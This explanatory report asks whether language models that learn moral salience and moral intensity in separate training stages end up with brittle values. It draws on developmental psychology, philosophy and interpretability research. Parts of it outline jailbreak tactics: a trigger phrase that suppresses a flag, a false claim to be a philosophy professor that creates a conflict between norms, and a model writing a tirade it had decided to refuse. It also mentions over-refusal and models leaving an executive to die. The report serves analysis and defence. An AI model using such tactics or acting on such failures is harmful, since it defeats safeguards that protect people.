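# Moral salience and moral intensity in AI: whether learning them separately makes values brittle

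## What moral salience and moral intensity mean, and how a language model is trained

A moral response has at least two parts: noticing that something matters morally, and reacting to it with some degree of strength. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. Researchers now also discuss them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the usual training process seems to teach the two parts at different times. A model learns moral concepts from an enormous body of text, and its developers later adjust how firmly it acts on them. One view is that this order makes a model's values fragile, or easy for a hostile user to get around. Other views are that the order makes no difference, or that the fragility has another cause.

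Suppose a manager mocks a junior colleague's work in a meeting, and the colleague goes red and stops talking. One person notices, changes the subject, and speaks to the manager afterwards. Another notices just as clearly but goes back to answering email. A third is reading the slides and misses it. At the next week's meeting, the manager forgets to thank someone for booking the room, and an onlooker demands a disciplinary hearing.

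A feature of a situation has *moral salience* if it matters morally. The humiliation is morally salient, unlike the colour of the slides, but the person reading the slides failed to detect it. *Moral intensity* is how strongly an agent responds to a moral concern once it has noticed one. The person with the email responded too weakly, and the onlooker responded far too strongly. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. In a language model, the strength of the response shows in conduct, for instance in whether the model mentions a concern in passing, attaches a warning or refuses to help.

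*Coupling* is the degree to which the strength of an agent's response depends on what the agent has detected. A well-coupled witness reacts more strongly if the manager does this every week, and less strongly if the mockery turns out to be an old joke between friends. One good response is weak evidence of coupling, because a person who has a quiet word with the manager after every meeting, whatever happened in it, will sometimes be right. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a study of language models that act as judges, uses *orientation* for responding to the right concerns and *calibration* for responding to them with the right strength.

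An observer may be unable to tell whether someone failed to notice a moral issue or noticed it and gave it little weight. In the 1970s a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed the evidence on the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank ruptured in rear collisions, and voted against a recall. The evidence included photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died. The coordinator later described a "muting of emotion" in the job, where a concern for human life that had once disturbed the coordinator's sleep became dispassionate. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of how psychologists measure moral sensitivity, presents the case as a failure to recognise what was at stake. The case fits a failure to care strongly enough at least as well, because the coordinator had looked at the photographs.

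### Two older frameworks

The phrase "moral intensity" has an earlier meaning that is likely to cause confusion. The management scholar Thomas Jones introduced it in 1991 for a property of the issue, regardless of who faces it. According to *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018), Jones objected that existing models of ethical decisions could not distinguish an egregious act, such as releasing a dangerous product, from a trivial one, such as pilfering office supplies. He therefore proposed six characteristics of the issue: the size of the harm, how far people agree that the act is wrong, the probability of the harm, how soon it will come, how close the victims are to the person deciding, and how concentrated the harm is. An act that injures 1,000 people has more intensity in this sense than one that injures ten people in the same way, even if nobody notices either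 act.

Later writers have applied the term to the person rather than the issue. In *How Does Moral Intensity Impact the Moral Judgments and Whistleblowing Intentions*, a study of 220 accountants, Sennetti, Shawver and Clements define it as the degree of feeling people have about the consequences of moral choices. This report uses "moral intensity" in a similar sense, always as a property of the agent.

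Jones's list is still useful as a rough answer to what an agent's strength of response should depend on. Size and probability of harm are easy to accept. Closeness and social agreement are more doubtful, since a harm does not shrink because its victims live far away or because most people approve of it. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers and found that only two of the six characteristics, size of harm and social agreement, were consistently linked to people's ethical decisions. Closeness was only weakly linked. So a model that learned to match human reactions would probably also learn to follow social agreement.

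The psychologist James Rest's four-component model, from the 1980s, describes what must happen psychologically in an agent before they behave morally. *Sensitivity* is recognising that there is a moral problem and seeing how one's actions affect others. *Judgement* is deciding which action is most justifiable. *Motivation* is how committed one is to that action, and *character* is carrying it out and persisting. Salience belongs under sensitivity. Intensity fits less neatly, because most of it falls under motivation but weighing one concern against another is already part of judgement.

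Rest held that the components are distinct, so a person can be strong in one and weak in another. He did not think they run in a fixed sequence, and later wrote with colleagues of complex loops running forward and backward between them. The measurements fit that picture reasonably well. Jordan describes a test in which dental students watch a professional encounter and then answer questions that show how many of its ethical issues they noticed. Their scores correlated with a standard test of moral judgement at 0.51 among first-year students (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and at 0.24 among third-year students, which was not statistically significant. *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale* reports a higher correlation, 0.726, between motivation and action in a sample of nursing students in mainland China. It suggests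 that standard clinical protocols may help to turn motivation into action. If so, a setting can partly make up for a weak link between the two in an individual.

Rest believed that there are "no moral cognitions completely devoid of affect", so he counted an emotional reaction as part of noticing a moral issue. Jordan finds three definitions of moral sensitivity in the literature: recognition plus an affective response, recognition alone, and recognition plus a sense of the issue's importance. Under the first, the colleague with the email was never morally sensitive, because that definition rules out noticing without reacting. Evidence can settle whether noticing and reacting occur separately only under the second definition. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses this narrower definition for language models. It defines moral sensitivity as the capacity to pick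 out morally relevant features from noisy, unfiltered information, and it scores the weighting of those features separately.

### What emotion might contribute

In a related dispute, psychologists disagree about whether emotion can make an act seem like a moral matter, or only makes an act that already seems wrong seem worse. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) treats these as separate claims, alongside the uncontroversial one that emotions often follow from moral judgements. If emotion is only an amplifier, anger makes people judge tax cheats and muggers more harshly but doesn't change their view of bad dancers. Disgust could turn a matter of taste into a matter of right and wrong if emotion is a moraliser.

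The best-known evidence for moralising comes from an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt. They hypnotised participants to feel brief disgust at an arbitrary word, then asked them to judge short stories, some of which contained the word. Participants judged theft, bribery and incest more harshly when the word appeared. They also judged a student-council representative more harshly for picking topics likely to stimulate discussion, which is not an offence. Avramova and Inbar nonetheless found very limited support for the moralising claim. One difficulty they report is that people call tax evasion wrong without feeling much about it.

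There is more evidence for amplification. In one experiment covered by the review, participants watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager and then judged unrelated cases of negligence. Among those who believed the attacker had escaped justice, angrier participants recommended harsher punishments. Anger had no such effect among those who had heard that he was caught and punished. The evidence on disgust has weakened since the review. Pooling fifty experiments gives an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, with some signs of publication bias. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) still treats the question as unresolved.

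If emotion moralises, a strong reaction comes before salience and helps create it, so a machine that encounters moral concepts without any reaction may not acquire them properly. If emotion only amplifies, a machine can learn the concepts first and the strength of reaction later, which is roughly the order in which developers train a language model. One way to test this in people is to study damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which links the value and emotional weight of an outcome to choice. Damage in adulthood can disturb that link in someone who learned the moral rules long before.

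### Brittle, exploitable and wrong

A company might use a language model to read meeting transcripts and flag mistreatment. If the model always sides with the most senior person present, its values are wrong, but they may still be sturdy enough that no rewording of the transcript will change them.

Values are *brittle* when a model fails to express them after small, morally irrelevant changes in wording, setting or further training. The company's model would have brittle values if it flagged the mockery in a transcript with full names but missed it in one with initials. Kilov and colleagues cite a real case from 2022, in which models had "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets, but researchers flipped their verdicts by rewording the scenarios without changing the moral content. Deciding which changes are morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. A line saying that the colleague had agreed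 to a comic roast, for example, ought to change the verdict.

*Exploitable* values are brittle values that someone can switch off or misdirect on purpose. Suppose the manager discovers that typing "training exercise" at the top of a transcript always prevents the flag. Ordinary users might trigger that weakness by accident once in a million transcripts, but the manager can trigger it every time. A low failure rate in everyday use is therefore weak evidence that a model's values will withstand someone who is looking for weaknesses.

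The opposite error, *over-refusal*, is declining a harmless request as though it were harmful, as when a model will not explain how to kill the weeds in a driveway. It resembles the demand for a disciplinary hearing, but it could have either of two causes. The model may have detected a harm that is not there, which is a fault of salience, or it may have responded too strongly to a trivial risk, which is a fault of intensity.

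### How developers train a language model

*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict text. A developer gathers trillions of words from books, websites and other sources and cuts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it.

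A network can predict how a story about the meeting continues more easily if it represents mockery, shame and embarrassed bystanders internally, so it learns moral concepts along with grammar. It also learns a good deal about moral intensity, because the text is full of people who are livid and people who shrug, and of courts that punish worse crimes more heavily. At this stage the network has no settled conduct of its own, and it will continue a bully's speech as fluently as a victim's complaint.

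*Post-training* is the later tuning that shapes how the model behaves. Developers often begin by training the model to imitate written examples of good replies. In preference tuning, which comes next, the model produces two replies to the same request, and a person, or another model following written guidelines, picks the better one. A plain choice between two replies records which is better but not by how much. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply the judges prefer. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs. Developers also tune models on tasks with checkable answers,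 such as programming problems.

Much of what users experience as a model's firmness, such as when it refuses, warns or simply helps, comes from post-training. But the two training stages only partly separate learning what matters from learning how strongly to react, though a common summary assigns the first to pretraining and the second to post-training. Pretraining text already shows strong and weak reactions. In post-training, a judge who prefers a refusal for the would-be poisoner and a friendly answer for the gardener ties the strength of the reaction to the content with every choice.

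### Looking inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Researchers treat a list of several thousand numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and look for patterns in where the points fall.

A *direction* is a line in that space along which a concept or behaviour varies, such as harmfulness or refusal. One simple way to find a direction for harmfulness is to subtract the average activation over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones. If d is the result, the dot product a·d measures how far a new activation a lies along the line, and adding a multiple of d to the activations moves them along it.

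A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether the activations carry a given piece of information, such as whether a request is dangerous. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too.

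### The causal question

The worry about separate learning conflates how a model was trained, the state of the finished model and a way it can fail. Suppose four requests have true severities of 0, 2, 4 and 10, and two models can both rank them correctly when asked. One responds with strengths of 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the other responds with 4 every time. The models have the same knowledge and the same average strength, but only the first couples its strength to severity. The second still need not be brittle, since it may respond with 4 however the requests are reworded.

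A third model also responds with 0, 2, 4 and 10, but the strength of its response depends on alarming vocabulary instead of the harm it can identify. In ordinary use it looks as good as the first model. If the worst request is reworded in bland, polite language, the response becomes far weaker, even though the model can still identify how severe the request is. The argument about separate learning depends on this kind of failure. It still needs evidence that learning concern and strength separately tends to produce models like this, and that such models fail more often in practice.

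The testable question is whether a model's conduct fails more often when it learns moral salience and moral intensity separately, holding fixed what it knows and how strongly it reacts on average. To test this directly, researchers could start with identical copies of one network, then train some on examples that pair a concern with a fitting strength of response and others on the same material split into separate stages. They would check that the copies detect moral features equally well and react equally strongly on average, then count failures under rewording, changes of setting and further training on unrelated tasks.

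Both controls matter because a copy that has learned less about harm will miss more of it, regardless of the order of its training. If a copy refuses nearly everything, it is hard to trick into doing damage and would look robust for reasons unrelated to coupling. Comparing commercial models can't replace this experiment, because those models also differ in size, data and developer.

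## The case that concern and strength of response must be learned together

The best argument for teaching a model moral salience and moral intensity together comes from theories of how people learn them. Martin Hoffman, James Blair and Antonio Damasio each describe a process in which the experience that teaches a person an act is harmful also determines how strongly they recoil from it.

### Hoffman and the crying child

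Suppose a four-year-old snatches a toy truck from another child, who bursts into tears. A parent could smack the four-year-old, withdraw affection, or point to the crying child and explain that snatching the truck made them cry. Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, called this last method *induction*. As *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* explains, he thought it worked better than the other two because it produces guilt based on empathy.

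Induction builds on what Hoffman called empathic distress, the tendency young children already have to become upset when someone near them is upset. While the child is still upset, the parent draws the child's attention to the victim and to the child's own part in what happened. The child's distress then becomes guilt at having upset the victim.

In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) singles out these encounters partly because they are so frequent. In his 1963 study of preschoolers, parents needed two or three attempts in an average encounter, and seventeen in one case. Another chapter of the same book, *Implications for Socialization and Moral Education*, describes the result as "emotionally charged scripts" that connect harmful acts to empathic distress and guilt, and that eventually work without the parent. For Hoffman, the moral question is whether the child holds back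 from harm, or feels guilty afterwards, even when nobody is watching.

The theory explains coupling well when visible distress matches the harm, but often the two don't match. A toddler may howl over a broken biscuit, while someone whose adviser has stolen their savings may not find out for a year. Hoffman answers that as children understand more, they can respond to a person's whole situation as well as to the feelings that person shows. So even in his account, children keep learning what matters long after they have developed the emotional reaction.

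### Blair and the brake on violence

In 1995 the psychologist Blair proposed a *violence inhibition mechanism*, a reflex-like response to seeing a sad or frightened face. According to Blair, Marsh and colleagues in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, bodily arousal rises, attention sharpens, and the brain's threat response usually makes the observer freeze. Learning then works by association. After a child has hit people and seen their distressed faces enough times, even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, which discourages the child from doing it again.

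The theory clearly resembles Hoffman's. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, cite him when they reject the assumption that punishment is what makes children moral. They argue that drawing children's attention to victims works best, and that teachers and other children, not parents, do much of this.

Blair later placed this learning in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that attaches good or bad associations to things. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) proposes that the amygdala links a harmful act to the victim's distress and sends the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) a forecast of how bad the outcome will be. The vmPFC represents that outcome, and other systems use this representation to choose a response.

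Two features of this model link noticing an act to reacting to it. First, the response is proportional to the emotional force the act has acquired through past learning, so the thought of a stabbing should produce a stronger recoil than the thought of a shove. Second, the amygdala sends signals back to the regions that represent the act, so a strong reaction makes the act stand out more.

Brain imaging gives the idea of proportion only modest support. Luo and colleagues, whose experiment Blair cites, found more activity in both regions when people looked at pictures of interpersonal violence than at pictures of property damage. But both regions were also more active for pictures of skydiving than for pictures of guitar playing, so the activity may have depended on how exciting the picture was.

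The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a different problem, which is that an earthquake causes terrible distress, yet nobody thinks it did wrong. Blair and colleagues reply that a second system, which represents other people's intentions, distinguishes what is wrong from what is merely bad. This is plausible, but it makes the theory somewhat less simple, because part of moral salience now comes from outside the emotional mechanism.

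They also give breaches of convention, such as talking in class, a separate emotional basis, in which a child holds back because they expect other people to be angry, especially someone of higher status. If the teacher allows talking, nobody will be angry, and talking no longer seems wrong. Hitting seems wrong even without a rule against it, because it still hurts the victim.

### Damasio and the body's warning

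Damasio, a neurologist, proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis* in the 1990s to explain how people make sensible choices without working through every consequence. A bad outcome produces a bodily state, such as a lurch in the stomach. The vmPFC learns to link kinds of situations with these states. When a similar option comes up again, the vmPFC reactivates the state, either in the body or only in the brain regions that map the body. The person feels a warning before reasoning the option through, and the warning is stronger when past outcomes were worse.

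The hypothesis covers choices of every kind, including investments. It explains how a harm someone has detected comes to influence a decision, but not how a person learns that harm is a moral matter. Hoffman and Blair say more about that.

### Smith on motivation that follows judgement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral judgement and motivation are tightly connected, without relying on a theory of childhood. Suppose a woman plans to vote for a party that promises lower taxes, and a friend convinces her that this would be wrong because of what the party would do to hospitals. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now be inclined to vote the other way. Smith held that motivation in such people reliably follows changes in moral judgement, and asked what could explain this.

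*Internalists* hold that motivation comes with the moral judgement itself, at least in a rational person, while *externalists* hold that it comes from a separate desire. Smith argued that externalists must explain the voter's new concern for patients as derived from a general desire to do whatever is right. He thought this misdescribes good people, who care about patients directly, and he called it a moral fetish to care about them only because morality requires it.

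Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the wider puzzle as three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs about facts, people who make them are normally motivated to act on them, and motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. If the third claim is true, someone can notice a wrong and not care.

Critics have focused on the charge of fetishism. Lillehammer (1997) denies that wanting to do what is right is a fetish, and argues that externalists can explain the good person's reliability without making that desire basic. Bosco (2025) also questions whether Smith's argument defeats externalism. Lillehammer's first point seems right. Most people would admire a nurse who has stopped feeling anything for a difficult patient but still gives good care because it is the right thing to do.

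For AI, Smith's argument is more useful for testing whether a model's conduct follows its moral judgement than for explaining how models learn. Researchers could give a model a new fact that ought to change its judgement, such as the colleague's agreement to a comic roast, and check whether its conduct changes to match. A model could pass however it was trained. It might not need emotion either, because Smith defends a form of moral rationalism in which reason connects judgement to motivation, whereas Hoffman, Blair and Damasio attribute that connection to feeling.

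### The argument applied to machines

*Moral Orientation and Calibration* applies the developmental argument to AI judges, which rate text in place of people. It starts from a principle associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb, that brain cells repeatedly active together become more strongly connected. On this account, socialisation "co-activates" people's sense of which concerns are relevant and their sense of how strongly to respond. Judge models learn these in separate training stages, so the two "never share the same activation history".

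That last claim is too strong, because what a model learned about harm in pretraining can be active while preference tuning adjusts its reply to a harmful request. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* also contains a more cautious version, in which the history "can differ" from the human one, and calls separability a testable hypothesis. Separation can even be convenient for one of the paper's proposed remedies, which is to rescale a judge's scores afterwards if it attends to the right concerns but reacts with the wrong strength.

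Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Damasio, make a parallel argument about empathy. They say that current work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on understanding or performing emotion and leaves out affect. A person can read other people's feelings expertly and still not care about them. As a remedy, they propose a machine that is itself vulnerable.

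Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man outlined such a machine in 2019. Engineers would give it internal variables that represent its own health and have it keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance, and good ones would steady it. Damasio told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that the machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable notes that threatening a system with shutdown could give it a reason to evade detection, a concern similar to Blair and Morton's doubts about punishing children.

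Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the idea on simulated agents that had to keep themselves healthy. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state. For others, the partner's distress also affected their own state. Across three simple environments, only the second group helped their partners. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) had reported the same contrast.

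In a simplified model, let d₁ be an agent's distance from its own healthy state and d₂ its partner's. An agent that only observes its partner knows d₂ but still tries to minimise d₁ alone. A coupled agent tries to minimise d₁ + w·d₂, where w is the weight it gives its partner's distress. If w is zero, better information about the partner gives the agent no reason to help unless helping also reduces d₁.

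So the simulations are good evidence that noticing distress is not enough to produce a reaction. They are weaker evidence for learning the two together, because the researchers built the coupling in. Yoshida and Man also had agents infer a partner's internal state from outward signs of emotion. They describe agents that learn to read emotions and "then to empathize", which is the order that worries defenders of joint learning.

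One proposal from online AI safety forums is to begin a language model's moral education early in pretraining. The model would first meet simple cases of harm, trust and coercion, presented as things that matter, and then the same patterns in more varied settings. Conflicts between values would come later, along with examples of agents that handle them well. The goal is *entanglement*, which means binding values so closely to the rest of the model that removing them would also damage its general abilities. The reasoning is that an attacker can easily remove a safety feature that is easy to isolate. Entanglement would also make it harder for developers to correct a value they had got wrong.

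Another forum proposal is to lead a model through its own reasoning about who deserves moral consideration and how much, ideally before preference tuning. This is meant to make the model harder to argue out of its values, because it will have examined the grounds for them. Neither proposal has yet been worked out in much detail.

### The premises

Put in its strongest general form, the argument has three premises.

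1. An agent that learns concern and strength of response together acquires one mechanism, in which detecting a concern sets the strength of the reaction.
2. An agent that learns them separately acquires two mechanisms and a link between them, and the link can fail while both mechanisms still work.
3. A link of this kind tends to fail in unfamiliar situations or under pressure.

If all three are true, separate learning makes values more brittle, and a hostile user who finds the weak link can exploit it.

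Evidence for the first premise has to come from human development and from models that learned both parts at once. If people acquire a single mechanism, early damage to emotional response should also stunt moral understanding, while damage in adulthood might spare it. But the premise is stronger than Blair's model, in which the amygdala informs the vmPFC and other systems then choose a response. The connections between these systems can also fail. It is easier to defend the claim that joint learning makes the link between concern and response sturdier, because the agent practises the response on the same wide range of cases from which it learned the concern.

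To test the second premise, researchers would need to find separate representations of harm and refusal inside a network, then change one and show that the other stays the same. Even a clear result would not show that the representations were separate because the model learned them separately, since a model that learned both at once might also have separate representations.

The third premise needs evidence from behavioural tests in which a model gives way under rewording or pressure but still identifies the harm when asked. If the model no longer recognises the harm, the failure is not evidence of a weak link between recognition and response. The main reason to expect that link to fail is that pretraining text describes harm in far more settings than post-training covers. In a setting that post-training did not cover, a model may recognise the harm but have no learned response to it.

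Blair's contrast between harm and convention suggests another reason. Preference tuning rewards replies that judges approve of, which is closer to learning from a teacher's anger than from a victim's distress. Restraint learned that way would probably weaken when a user announces that the rules are off, or when nobody in authority seems to be watching. The comparison is loose, since judges often disapprove of a reply because it would hurt someone.

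Even if all three premises hold, a single mechanism may not be safer overall. Blair and colleagues note that people who see no victim in an act treat it as a breach of convention. Someone could therefore defeat an agent with a single mechanism by hiding the victim, because the agent would neither notice the harm nor react to it. A model with separate mechanisms might still recognise the harm, and a second safety check could use that recognition.

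### Three predictions

If the link between recognising a moral concern and responding strongly enough to it can fail on its own, models should sometimes recognise a danger and not act on it. A model might correctly call a plan dangerous in one conversation but help with it in another, where the user has presented it as a scene for a novel. If the argument is right, this should happen more often when models learn concern and strength of response separately. A single case is weak evidence, because developers also train models to be helpful, and the model may have recognised the danger but given more weight to the request.

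If a model learns concern and strength of response separately, its reactions should also be out of proportion to the severity it reports. The comparison has to use the model's own severity ranking so that errors in salience don't affect the result. The errors should run in both directions, so the same model might give a stern lecture about weedkiller and a mild caveat about something deadly. A model might also refuse to blackmail an executive but leave the executive to die in pursuit of the same goal. A model that was uniformly too strict would not fit the prediction, because lowering its overall level of response would fix the problem.

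The third prediction is that training the two parts together makes a model more robust. Testing it is the most informative, because careless preference data could produce the other two predicted patterns regardless of training order. If jointly trained copies of a network fail less often than separately trained ones in a controlled comparison, better coupling between the two parts is the most likely explanation. But if separately trained models improve just as much when developers give them more varied tuning examples, the original failures probably came from too little variety in the examples, and learning the two parts at different times probably did little harm.

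## The case that separate learning is harmless, and the case that the fault lies elsewhere

Hoffman, Blair and Damasio all think emotional reactions are central to turning moral knowledge into conduct. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that one of those reactions, feeling another person's pain, makes people behave worse. If he is right, developers have less reason to copy the way people acquire their reactions, and might do better to set how strongly a model responds separately and deliberately. Other critics agree that models' values are brittle but blame other causes, such as narrow safety tuning or the character a model is playing.

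### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2016) compares empathy to a spotlight. Empathy makes people kinder to whoever it lands on, but it may land in the wrong place. He borrows an example from the psychologist Dan Batson, in which a dying girl called Sheri Summers is low on the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. When people are asked to decide as the hospital's administrator, most leave the list alone because the children above her have waited longer and need the treatment more. But when Batson asks people to imagine her pain, they tend to move her up, which pushes another child down.

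Empathy also responds poorly to numbers. Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, imagines that a faulty vaccine has made an eight-year-old girl extremely sick, but that stopping the vaccination programme would cause a dozen other children to die. It is easy to empathise with the girl but impossible to empathise with the dozen, because nobody knows who they would be. People who can see that the programme should continue must therefore be relying on something other than empathy.

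Bloom accepts David Hume's point that people need a motive to do the right thing as well as the ability to work out what it is. He thinks guilt, shame, concern for one's reputation and compassion can all supply that motive. By compassion he means caring about people without sharing their suffering. Good doctors, he says, understand and care about their patients but don't feel their pain. He rejects Hoffman's claim that morality begins with empathy. According to Bloom, children between one and three already show kindness and concern, while empathy in his sense develops later and less reliably.

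Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Empathy and its discontents*, agree that empathy is biased but think compassion is just as bad. In earlier experiments, compassion fell as the number of victims rose, both in what people reported and in their bodily responses. Reasoning can go wrong too, as when people would rather save 20 people out of 25 than 22 out of 300. Västfjäll and colleagues also defend emotion as a way to get people to act. A photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy, may lead someone to set up a monthly donation that continues long after the feeling has faded.

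Their reply weakens Bloom's case for compassion, but his main point survives. In the vaccine example, an empathic reaction is stronger for one sick child than for twelve deaths because its strength depends on how vivid the victim is. The concern and the reaction are poorly coupled, even though the person learned them together. Bloom still wants the strength of a reaction to depend on what someone has detected, but he wants reasoning to connect the two. If he is right, a model that learned its reactions from human ones would respond too strongly to a single named victim and too weakly to a thousand anonymous ones.

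Bloom later wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) with three colleagues, some of whom he had disagreed with about empathy. They gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments. It expressed sympathy for strangers and for different ethnic and religious groups, and cited fairness when it declined to favour the person it had sympathised with. These were informal tests of an early chatbot, but the results count slightly against Christov-Moore and colleagues, who expect artificial empathy without affect to promote sociopathic behaviour. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that a chatbot with unlimited sympathy might encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. Such a chatbot would respond warmly to the user without noticing that the partner would be hurt.

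### Checking the parts separately

Many courts decide guilt first and the sentence afterwards, so an appeal court can shorten a sentence without reopening the verdict. Engineers have a similar reason to separate how a model recognises harm from how it responds. Suppose h(x) is the severity of harm the model detects in a request x, and the strength of its response is s = g(h(x)). Engineers can test h on requests of known severity, and test g by checking that the response rises with severity at the right rate. If the model recognises harm well but overreacts to all of it, they can adjust g without changing h.

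Testing the two parts separately also takes less work. With 1,000 kinds of situation and ten levels of severity, it takes about 1,010 checks, compared with 10,000 for testing every combination. But this is enough only if the response depends solely on detected severity. If it also depends on the wording, w(x), the true formula is s = g(h(x), w(x)), and both parts could pass their tests while the whole model failed. Engineers who build the parts separately still have to test the link between them.

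A separate measure of harm is also useful as a backup. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to read a model's own assessment of harm partway through a reply. The researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then apply a probe to the activations there. The probe identified harmful replies more clearly the further they had gone, and the signal was much stronger at the marker than at the last word the model had written. So a model may hold information that its reply is harmful while still writing it, and a second system could use that information to stop the reply. Latent Guard, a safeguard that reads a model's internal representation of harmfulness, relies on a similar idea.

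A backup helps more when it makes different mistakes from the model. If a model wrongly helps with one harmful request in 100 and an independent monitor misses one in 100, about one harmful request in 10,000 will get past both. A probe on the model's own activations is less independent, because it can't detect a harm that the model hasn't represented. It is still a good defence when the model recognises a harm but that recognition only weakly affects its response.

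### Lazar's bet on moral reasoning

The philosopher Seth Lazar works mostly on the recognition side. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he divides what he calls normative competence into two abilities. *Analytical* competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. *Practical* competence is being disposed to act accordingly. Either can exist without the other, since a person may know exactly what they ought to do and not want to do it, or be reliably kind but hopeless at explaining reasons.

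The distinction between analytical and practical competence is close to the one between salience and intensity, but it isn't the same. Analytical competence includes judging how much a concern matters, so a model with full analytical competence could know that a request deserves a firm refusal. If it helped anyway, it would lack practical competence.

Lazar's group has mostly studied analytical competence, and he admits that alignment depends much more on practical competence. He notes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a PhD in moral philosophy is the most direct route. He calls the group's work a bet that could turn out to be wrong.

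He makes the bet mainly because AI agents will face far more situations than anyone can write rules for, so something has to interpret the rules automatically. This applies to outside safeguards too, since a company that relies on a separate program to block dangerous replies has only moved the moral judgement into that program. Developers therefore need good moral recognition however they connect it to conduct, which is a decent argument for working on recognition first.

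It is a weaker argument for thinking the connection will come easily. Lazar suspects that nothing fundamental prevents analytical competence from becoming practical, but he also says that this requires coherence between a model's representations and its dispositions to act, which is close to what this report calls coupling. His study of blind refusal, in which models refused to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, suggests that post-training can pull conduct away from good judgement.

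If separate learning is harmless, separately trained copies of a network should do as well as jointly trained ones in a controlled comparison. Better moral reasoning should also improve conduct without special training to connect the two. And if a model overreacts, a later adjustment to how strongly it responds should still work when users reword their requests or raise unfamiliar topics. Defenders of joint learning would expect such an adjustment to work only on the cases engineers used to make it.

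### Millière on conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks models' values are flawed, but his explanation has little to do with the order of learning. Developers tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Millière argues that many of the most persistent attacks work by creating such a conflict. In one, the user claims to be a philosophy professor who needs a realistic, step-by-step account of a mass killing for tomorrow's ethics class, so refusing looks like failing to help a teacher.

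Millière uses W. D. Ross's distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which carries some weight but can be outweighed, and what someone ought to do all things considered. If keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident, the promise still counts for something, but preventing the accident counts for more. People can stop and weigh duties like these. Suppose an employee gets an urgent call from a supposed colleague asking for access to confidential files. The employee may feel pressure to help, but might then ask what would happen if the caller were lying and whether there is a safer way to help.

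People often skip this step, especially when they are tired, frightened or in a hurry, and fraudsters try to put them in that state. Millière still thinks people are much harder to manipulate than models, because they can deliberate and can learn when to do it. The difference is hard to measure, since nobody can try thousands of versions of the same trick on one employee.

In his account, preference tuning makes models refuse requests like those in the tuning data. A model that has learned to refuse questions about bombs will probably refuse questions about missiles. But when a prompt triggers two dispositions at once, the wording determines which one the model acts on. Developers can train the model to resist a trick after they discover it, and attackers then look for another.

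Millière found that this problem persists in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. He tested DeepSeek R1, which was among the best of these models in early 2025, and the reasoning often made little difference. R1 sometimes noted that it ought to check for a safety problem and then supplied the harmful material. In another test, he asked it for a hateful tirade against philosophers and told it to consider first whether the request broke its guidelines. R1 decided to refuse, but then wrote out the tirade sentence by sentence while assessing each one.

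A defender of joint learning could also use these examples, since R1 identified the harm but didn't act accordingly. The two sides disagree about what R1 lacked. Millière thinks it was deliberation that detects the conflict between norms, judges how much each one matters in the situation, and controls what the model does next. Developers could try to teach this kind of deliberation after pretraining, without giving the model anything like a child's distress at a victim's tears.

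OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* is an attempt to do so. OpenAI first trains the model to refer to the relevant safety policies in its reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning, with a second model that has access to the policies as the judge. Millière reports that the o1 model, trained this way, became better at blocking harmful content and also rejected fewer legitimate requests, whereas a model that had simply become stricter would have rejected more. But 28% of attacks in a demanding test still succeeded against o1, so the method was only a partial remedy.

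If Millière is right, attacks that create a conflict between norms should work better than attacks that only disguise a harm, and training a model to deliberate should help even if it learned moral concepts and how strongly to respond at different times. Defenders of joint learning would still expect some models to deliberate well, reach the right verdict and fail to act on it.

### Safety in the first few words

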